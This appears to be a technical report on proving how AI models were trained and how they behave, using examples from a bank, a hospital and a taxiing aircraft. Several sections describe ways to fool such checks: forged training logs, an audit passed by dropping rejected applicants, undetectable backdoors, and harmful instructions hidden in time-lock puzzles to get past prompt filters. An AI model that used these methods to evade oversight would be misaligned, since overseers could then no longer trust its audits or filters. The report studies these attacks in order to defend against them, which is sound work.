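A training program changes a neural network's weights in thousands or millions of small steps. In each step, it takes a batch of examples, calculates which changes would reduce the model's errors on them, and makes those changes. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, but a checker can repeat a few of them.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to prove how a model was trained. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and keeps the batches used in between. A checker starts from one save, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next save, allowing a small tolerance for rounding differences. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that this tolerance let someone who had stolen a finished model invent a series of saves leading up to it. The forger put the saves so close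 together that each gap was within the tolerance, then constructed batches that hardly moved the weights. The forgery passed the checks and took less work than honest training. Jia and several co-authors reported forgeries that needed less computation in 2023, and concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) leaves much less room for rounding differences, because its system repeats a step with the same compiled program on the trainer's own machines. For every step, a signed log records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after step 50 must match the one before step 51, so the trainer can't swap the weights between entries. The system then repeats a random 1% of the steps. With a 2-billion-parameter language model split over two GPUs,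 this slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. The log also lets a checker ask whether a particular text was part of the training.

As with checks on 1% of replies, the system would almost certainly notice 500 false training steps but could easily miss a few. Liu and Sharma added undeclared text to training runs and detected nearly every amount large enough to implant bad behaviour. But they spread the text evenly over the run, and a trainer who packed it into five large batches would escape detection 95% of the time.

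The trainer's own computer also runs the checking program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and make the bold assumption that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. In 2002, Stanley Chow and colleagues proposed a well-known way to hide a cryptographic key in program code, and other cryptographers extracted the key two years later. The new system may be harder to break, and the risk seems acceptable for its main purpose, a public leaderboard of academic training runs. A banking supervisor would do better to have the checking program run on a chip with attestation.

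With enough effort, a trainer could also fabricate a consistent log of a training run that never happened. To prevent this, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes placing a device on the network cables between the trainer's machines. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the model's architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the trainer commits to intermediate results while the device records hashes of the traffic. An auditor later picks some steps, and the trainer proves in zero knowledge that the declared program and data produce both the committed results and the recorded traffic.

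The proposal estimates that its design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the GPUs would have to compute in a fixed order, and that a working version would take about three years to build. One copy of such a model's weights takes up 810 GB, so the proposal suggests keeping only the last 100 steps (81 TB) readily available. To check older steps, the trainer would need a larger archive or would have to recompute them from an earlier save. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both now important for large language models.

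### Proving every step

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the supervisor doesn't need to repeat any steps. The bank proves that

W = Train(D),

where W stands for the weights in commitment C and D for the committed records, including any random choices made in training. The supervisor sees neither the weights nor the records.

Proofs of training take a lot of computation because each training step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and then updates all the weights. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proved such steps for an image network with 10 million parameters. Each step took 882 seconds to prove, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), so a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Kaizen folds the proof of each step into the next, so checking the combined proof takes only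 130 milliseconds. A later system, VeriLoRA, proved single steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

The bank may be able to use XGBoost instead of a neural network, as many lenders do. XGBoost is a program that builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, and one of its three test datasets is about credit defaults. It saves work by checking the finished trees instead of growing them again. Growing a tree means sorting the records into branches level by level, which takes a lot of computation to prove when the branches are secret. ZKBoost runs every record through the finished tree to see where it ends up, adds up the results from the bottom of the tree to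 the top, and checks that each split was the best one available. It can check all the trees in parallel because the bank supplies the complete model at the start.

Like the proofs of inference, ZKBoost needs a version of the model that uses exact arithmetic. This version's accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's on all the datasets. The bank should test and deploy this same version, or the proof of training will not apply to the model it tested.

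zkLLMPoT appeared in October 2026, and its title promises a proof of training for large language models. In fact it proves no training step, and the training data play no part in it. Liang and colleagues certify the result of training instead. The auditor and the trainer agree on a measure, normally the loss, which is a number that rises the worse a model predicts the next token of a text. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor picks the test texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on those texts. The proof uses sumchecks and table lookups, as Sable does, and the design hides the weights.

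The loss can still be useful evidence. In one published case that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. Since *e*^1.32 is about 3.7 and *e*^0.99 about 2.7, the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 2.7. A hospital could ask for such a proof on notes like its own, although a provider that had copied somebody else's medical model would also pass.

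Liang and colleagues report that, for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters run on 512 tokens of text, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds to make and under half a second to check. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, once per model. They timed each kind of operation separately on made-up numbers and added up the results, rather than timing complete proofs. For the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, they interpolated some of the times.

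| Evidence | What it shows about the training | What the supervisor has to trust | Largest model | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Somebody vouches for it | The signer | Any size | Almost none |
| Training Witnesses | A record of every step, with 1% repeated | The scrambled checking program | 2 billion parameters | Training up to 19% slower |
| Kaizen | Every step is correct | The cryptography and the checking software | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
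| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step is correct | As above | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds per step |
| ZKBoost | The whole training of a tree model is correct | As above | Tree models on three real datasets | A third to a sixth of an older system's proving time, measured on random forests |
| zkLLMPoT | Nothing, only the finished model's loss on the auditor's texts | As above | 13 billion parameters | About 131 seconds per proof at that size |

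ZKBoost already looks like a realistic choice for the bank. Signed records and tests of the finished model are the best evidence available for the hospital's language model, because nobody has yet proved the full training of a model that large.

### Proving a test result on hidden data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that covers both training and testing. The trainer commits to the data and the order in which they will be used, then proves the training steps. A user can then ask the trainer to compute any function of the data and the weights, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates, and the trainer returns the answer with a proof. Both proofs contain a hash of the final weights, so the trainer can't prove the training of one model and audit a different one.

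Confidential-PROFITT, by Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), builds the fairness rule into training. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than £30,000. The training program normally picks the questions that best separate good borrowers from bad ones, but under Confidential-PROFITT it must also avoid questions whose answers reveal too much about a protected attribute such as sex. The bank then proves that it trained the tree under this rule, without revealing the tree or the records.

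*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) adds an audit of the decisions that customers later receive, which neither method covers. The bank proves that the certified model made these decisions and that the difference between the groups stayed below a public limit. Customers don't have to take part, and the auditor learns only broad demographic figures and an upper limit on the model's size.

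The choice of test data can undermine any of these proofs. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider who knows the test set in advance can prepare training data so that the model gets over 99% of the test cases right but under 30% of new cases from the same population. A proof of training doesn't expose this, because the provider follows the training procedure exactly. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

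Proofs of differentially private training have a related weakness. The privacy guarantee assumes that each person contributes one record. If the bank enters somebody's record five times, a promised privacy loss of 1 can become 5 for that person, even though the proof that the bank followed the private training procedure is still valid.

### Sixty missing applicants

Suppose the supervisor allows the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The bank's model approves 620 of 1,000 applicants in the first group and 550 of 1,000 in the second. The gap is

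|620/1,000 − 550/1,000| = 0.070,

or 7 points, so the bank fails. Now suppose it leaves out 60 of the rejected applicants in the second group before it commits to the test data. The gap becomes

|620/1,000 − 550/940| = 0.035,

or 3.5 points. The bank can give a valid proof of this figure, because the committed model really does make these decisions on the committed records. It didn't even have to leave out 60 people, since 36 would have brought the gap down to 4.9 points.

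The bank could do this because it knew whom the model would reject. If it has to commit to the list of applicants before the model exists, it has to guess, though it can guess fairly well because people with low incomes and missed payments are often refused loans. An early list also gives the bank time to fit the model to the people on it, which is the problem Luck and colleagues describe. They propose that the bank commit to the model first and the auditor draw the test cases afterwards.

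The supervisor can get the benefits of both orders by using new applications. The bank first commits to the model, then enters every new application in a committed register before the model scores it. When the register closes, a random seed from outside the bank selects the test cases by number. If the seed selects application 4,117, the bank has to use that application in the proof, whatever the model decided.

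The sample also has to be large enough. For a random sample of 1,000 applicants per group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45/1,000) = 0.022,

or 2.2 points. A model with a true gap of 7 points would therefore show a gap below 5 in about 18% of samples. If the bank could take the test five times with fresh samples, it would pass at least once with a probability of 63%, so the auditor has to count the failed attempts too. With 10,000 applicants per group, the chance of passing by luck falls to about one in 500 per attempt.

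Luck and colleagues make a similar calculation for accuracy. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 10,000 random cases and accepts it if its measured error is at most two points above the limit. The chance of accepting a model whose true error is more than four points above the limit is then below one in a thousand.

Random sampling can't select an application that never entered the register. To prevent omissions, someone other than the bank has to record the applications as they arrive. A credit bureau could do this if the bank requests a report on every applicant, and it could sign each record. But signatures on individual records would not have exposed the bank in the example, because the 940 remaining records are all genuine. To reveal that 60 are missing, the bureau also has to sign the total for each group or number the records consecutively. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person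 sign their own record with their own key, which would stop the bank from entering anyone twice. They leave an efficient version to future work.

With these repairs, the supervisor can establish that the bank ran the committed model on a random sample from a complete register, as agreed, and that the gap was 7 points. This does not show whether the people in the register represent everyone the lending affects. People who expect a refusal may never apply, and if more of them belong to the second group, the measured gap understates the difference in access to credit. To find out, the supervisor would need to survey people who are not in the bank's data.

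## Proving what a neural network does

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a set, even if the set contains far more images than anyone could test. Testing a credit model on a random sample of applicants can show how often it goes wrong, but not that it never does. When an aircraft is taxiing, rare errors matter more than the average error, because a series of bad position estimates can take the plane off the runway.

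The user gives the verifier a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier then searches the set for an input whose output breaks the condition. It may find such a counterexample, prove that there is none, or run out of time.

### One small network, three bounds

Most neural networks alternate weighted sums with simple functions. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

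y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose an engineer has to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each number. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a result between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim. The two ReLUs cannot both reach 2, because x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic does not account for the inputs the two units share.

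Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which is z/2 + 1. Replacing each ReLU with this line gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3, but the engineer needs 2.5.

The third method splits the problem by the sign of each ReLU's input, since a ReLU is a plain linear function once its sign is known:

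- If both sums are positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is positive, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is positive, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- If neither is positive, y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. This bound is exact, but the number of cases doubles with every ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

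Branch-and-bound combines the last two methods and splits only where the relaxation is too loose. In the example, the verifier first gets a bound of 3, which is too high, so it splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If this sum is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this half needs no further splitting. If the sum is positive, the bound is still 3, and the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both new cases give a bound of 2. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of four, and in a large network, closing one branch early can avoid billions of cases.

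In a deep network, the verifier relaxes each layer in turn and traces the resulting lines back to the inputs, a method called bound propagation. Each relaxation adds slack, so the bounds usually get looser with depth. The best tools therefore adjust the lines to suit the property being proved. For example, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so the tool can choose the slope that gives the tightest bound.

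### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities so that it can handle ReLUs. They tested it on ten properties of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the system's 45 networks has 300 ReLUs. A network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

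Some of the original proofs took days, and some runs never finished. At the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Thirteen tools competed in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2026, compared with eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and branch-and-bound on a graphics card. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of these queries concern tiny networks with about 4,000 parameters. Without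 them, its share falls to 91%. A deliberately simple tool that uses counterexample search and relaxation but no splitting settled 46%.

| Set of queries | Parameters per network | Numbers that can vary | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice fits the situation | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Similar sentences get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
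| Taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 60 of 60 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |

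A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces. The way a network is written also matters. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify, because more of their ReLUs can be either active or inactive over the inputs being checked.

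Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. The competition included such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One labelled 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct however the colour values change, provided each changes by no more than 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Even for these networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

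Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to verify. They multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products badly. The competition's two transformer classifiers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Llama 4 Maverick, which Anthropic used to test FlashProve, has about five million times as many parameters.

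### Who checks the verifier?

A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check, so the verifier belongs in the trusted base. In the competition, NeuralSAT came fourth overall with 94 answers marked wrong or unsupported, and α,β-CROWN had one. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so an error may go unnoticed if every tool wrongly reports that a property holds. Two sets of queries address this. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and the other includes properties with counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches.

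Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 queries with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Despite these results, an aviation authority might reasonably hesitate to rely on a proof from a program that a language model wrote. In the long term, the organisers aim to make every tool produce a proof that a separate program can check. The authority would then have to trust only the checker, not the verifier.

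A high score doesn't mean that a tool proved its answers. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges isn't a proof. It got full marks on the taxiing aircraft benchmark but gave two wrong answers on the image generator benchmark.

### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts it again. In real arithmetic the output equals the input, so for inputs between 0 and 5 a verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 5. But if the input is 5 and the network runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the computer rounds 100,000,005 to 100,000,008, and the output is 8.

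This network is contrived, but verification can also fail on ordinary networks. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found slightly altered images that a network misclassified even though an exact verifier had certified it as robust to such alterations.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample that barely breaks a condition, since another computer may round differently. Ladner and colleagues describe a rule the competition introduced in 2026, under which the input must meet its conditions exactly and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example can't overrule another tool's proof. This makes the scoring repeatable, but the network could still behave differently on an aircraft's own computer.

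One remedy is to include the rounding in the proof, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another is to deploy an integer version of the network and prove the property for that version, including its rounding steps.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works for networks that are too large for bound propagation. The user adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far somebody can change the original image without changing the outcome of this vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes (more than half), the label is safe within the distance

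R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

Changing the image by a distance *d* shifts the noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than R. The argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so the network's size affects only how much compute it takes to run.

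Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 allows a change of half the range in a single colour value, or of 0.0013 in each of the 150,528 values of a typical test photograph, which is about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at this distance for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

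The certificate covers the vote, not a single run of the original network, so the aircraft would have to run the network many times per picture for the certificate to apply. The certificate is also probabilistic, because nobody can compute *p* exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated *p* from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. TaxiNet, which estimates a position instead of choosing a label, would need a variant of the method.

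### Writing down the property

All these methods need a precise specification. Stability under small pixel changes is easy to specify: the network must give the same label to image *x* and to every image whose colour values each differ from those of *x* by at most ε. But this doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that always mistakes a taxiway for a car park also satisfies it.

The property "the network recognises a taxiway" is much harder to specify, because the verifier would need a mathematical description of every picture that shows one. Nobody can write such a description, which is why engineers train networks for this task.

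The competition's taxiing queries avoid the problem by replacing the camera with a second neural network, which draws the runway picture from four numbers: the plane's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats this network and the controller as a single network with four inputs. It can then prove a statement about all positions and headings in a range, but only for pictures the second network can draw. If that network never draws the plane's own shadow, which caused errors in TaxiNet, the proof doesn't cover pictures with the shadow in them. The property also only requires the controller's output to stay close to a simple formula, and whether the plane then stays near the centreline depends on how it moves between pictures.

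The moving-camera queries use real geometry instead, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on an aircraft's wing vibrates far more than that.

Text is also hard to verify because half a word has no meaning, so there is no obvious "small change" to a sentence. The safeNLP queries, some of which concern medical questions to chatbots, start from a sentence and several rewordings of it. A language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether a small network gives the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains all these lists. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample could be harmless, because many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, and nobody verifies the language model that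 produces the numbers. This method could help a hospital test a filter for dangerous questions, but not the discharge summaries themselves.

The bank's specification is the easiest of the three. It requires that a higher income, all else equal, never lowers the score. This compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's old specification format couldn't express directly but the version introduced in 2026 can. If the bank uses decision trees, it needs a different kind of verifier but the same specification. The bank and its supervisor decide whether this is the right rule for lending.

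### Checking the answer instead of the model

Sometimes the user can check an answer without knowing anything about the model that produced it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to give each answer with a proof that a simple, hand-written program checks. The checker has to be sound for every input and against every possible model.

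As an experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the answer. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. The checker can divide to confirm that 53 goes into both, but it also needs to know that no larger number does. A proof can consist of two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, because

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left side, so it must divide 53 and can't be larger than 53. If a model output 1 as the answer, it would also need two whole numbers that make the left side equal to 1, and none exist because the left side is always a multiple of 53.

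The checker's guarantee holds for every input, but the model produces convincing proofs only at some average rate. If the model convinces the checker on a share β of inputs and the checker's soundness error is *s*, the model is right on at least β − *s* of them. With β = 0.9 and a negligible *s*, about one user in ten gets a rejected answer and has to try again or find another source. That delay may be acceptable for a calculation, but not for controlling a taxiing plane.

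The checker can also help train the model. The model attempts answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the checker accepts. Related methods have since become widespread in training language models.

Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof. But producing the proof may take an infeasible amount of work. The GKR protocol avoids this problem for computations that split into many parallel parts. Checking an answer is also useful only if it takes less work than finding the answer, as is often true for equations, timetables and formal mathematical proofs.

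Above all, somebody has to define a correct answer. For a discharge summary, the model could cite a line of the notes for every medicine it mentions, and a short program could check that the medicine appears in that line. The program couldn't check whether the summary leaves out something important, because there is no agreed definition of a complete summary. Similarly, a camera image doesn't prove the plane's true position. A single credit score can't show that a higher income never lowers the score, because that is a property of the whole model.

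*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the checker as well, instead of writing it by hand. This could extend the idea to tasks that nobody can define exactly, but training alone doesn't prove that the checker is sound, so somebody would have to verify it too.

### Backdoors that no fast test can find

A general checker would take any model as input and report whether it is safe. Cryptographers have proved that there are models that no such checker can judge correctly, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

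A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues describe two main ways to plant one. The first works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input, such as the last bits of an image's pixels, form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find a difference, but someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

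The second construction withstands even a full inspection of the architecture, weights and training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what follows. The attacker uses the prescribed training program and data, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a backdoor. If a certain problem about hidden patterns in noisy data is hard, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from numbers that were really chosen at random. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

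This also limits neural-network verifiers. Suppose a fast verifier never certifies a model that lacks the property it checks, and the backdoor breaks that property. The verifier then can't certify the backdoored model. If it regularly certified honest models, someone could use it to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. So it must also fail to certify nearly all honest models. A slow verifier might still succeed, and the theorem doesn't cover every way of training a network.

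The construction also affects what a bank has to prove about training. A zero-knowledge proof that the bank ran the stated program on the stated records doesn't rule out this backdoor if the bank chose the random numbers. The supervisor should require that these numbers come from a seed the bank can't influence, and that the proof covers how the program uses the seed.

In 2024, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, and the attacker has planted a trigger at 5. The user picks a random number, say 7, asks the model about 7 and about 5 + 7 = 12, and subtracts the answers to get 24 − 14 = 10, without ever giving the model the 5. The user repeats this with other random numbers so that the correct results outweigh an occasional bad one. The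 method has proven guarantees when the truth is close to certain simple kinds of function, such as linear functions or polynomials, which is a strong assumption for credit risk or runway images.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only influence the labels of the training examples. If training can teach the model the trigger rule from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Consistent with this, in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could learn the trigger rule for every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

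The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko leaves open how to get them. The theorem covers reconstructing the trigger rule, but not detecting a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or write directly into the weights, so it is consistent with the 2022 constructions.

### Filters outside the model

Many companies use filters to block dangerous prompts to a language model or dangerous replies from it. The main theorem of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

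The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One kind repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. With 33 = 3 × 11, five squarings take 2 to 4, 16, 25, 31 and back to 4. Someone who knows the primes can skip these steps by working out that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every ten exponents, so 2³² leaves the same remainder as 2², which is 4. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do all the squarings in order. With large primes, the puzzle's creator can set how long it takes to solve by choosing the number of squarings, which can be in the billions.

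The attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the choice of words. An ordinary writer might pick "large" or "big" at random, but the attacker uses the choice to encode one bit. The model runs long enough to recover and solve the puzzle, while the filter does not. In two variants, the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. If standard encryption methods are secure, no efficient filter can then detect the harmful prompts, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

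A separate theorem, which also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, covers filters that check replies. For every language model, there is another with a similar running time whose replies are harmful under some definition of harm, but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's replies. A further result shows that filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them fail against some models if there are watermarks (hidden marks in generated text) that survive the same kinds of rewriting.

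Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that certain models defeat the filters. The researchers acknowledge that these models may be contrived, though they point out that attacks once considered contrived have later caused real losses. The theorems also don't show that access to the weights would be enough, and the second backdoor construction shows that for some models it isn't.

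The theorem about replies matters only where harm is hard to recognise. If a short program can decide whether a reply breaks a rule, that program can serve as the filter. The hospital can therefore still block any draft that lists a medicine missing from the patient's notes, whichever model wrote it.

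## Building the surrounding system from verified parts

The hospital's medicine filter is an ordinary program, and engineers can prove far more about ordinary programs than about a language model. If they arrange such programs carefully around a learned component, many of the component's mistakes do little harm. Different sectors can also share much of this software, such as the operating-system kernel, and reuse the same proofs.

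### A helicopter with hackers on board

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a DARPA programme that tested this idea against professional attackers. The researchers worked on an open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Before the researchers changed anything, a team of hired hackers (the red team) spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The hackers made the quadcopter ignore its operator in mid-flight, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves.

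The researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that this code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, a mistake behind many hacks. They also proved that the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually gets to the motor controller. An attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives. The red team got another six weeks, again with all the source code, and couldn't break in remotely. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

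The second trial is closer to the problem of a learned component. The researchers added an unverified camera application, running on Linux, to the computer that handled communications with the ground. A small kernel called seL4 isolated the application from the verified code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program can use. This time the red team started with administrator rights inside the Linux part, as if an attack on the camera software had already succeeded. In six weeks they couldn't break out of the Linux part or disrupt the vehicles. The quadcopter kept flying even when they completely destroyed the camera application during a flight.

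seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Its makers needed two person-years to design and write it, 11 more to prove it correct, and another nine to improve their proof tools. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. It shows that the code does what its specification requires and that the kernel can keep two programs from influencing each other. The team also proved that the machine code matches the C, which removes the compiler from the trusted base.

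If the system ran on seL4, a crashed or hacked TaxiNet couldn't overwrite the steering program. It could still send that program a wrong position, because its function is to send positions. The quadcopter could do without its camera application, but the taxiing aircraft needs its camera to steer.

### Proofs for everyday cryptography

The proofs and commitments in an assurance case depend on cryptographic code, the kind of software where companies have taken verification furthest. Apple's cryptographic library, corecrypto, runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. In *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026), Apple explains how it verified two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures.

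Apple's engineers translated their C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and a tool called SAW proved that the translation matched the code. Another program converted the Cryptol into Isabelle, where the engineers had also written out the official standard. They then proved the converted version equivalent to the standard in more than 50,000 steps. Some of the C routines also have faster versions hand-written in assembly, and the engineers proved each of these equivalent to the routine it replaces.

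The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, have produced wrong output that existing tests would not have caught. Apple lists gaps in the guarantee. It assumes that the compiler works correctly, and SAW couldn't cover every message length for ML-DSA. Apple also relied on tests rather than proofs to check whether the program's running time leaks secrets.

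To verify SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, Microsoft's engineers write new algorithms in Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors. Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where the engineers prove that the program gives the right answer and never panics (crashes deliberately). *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example.

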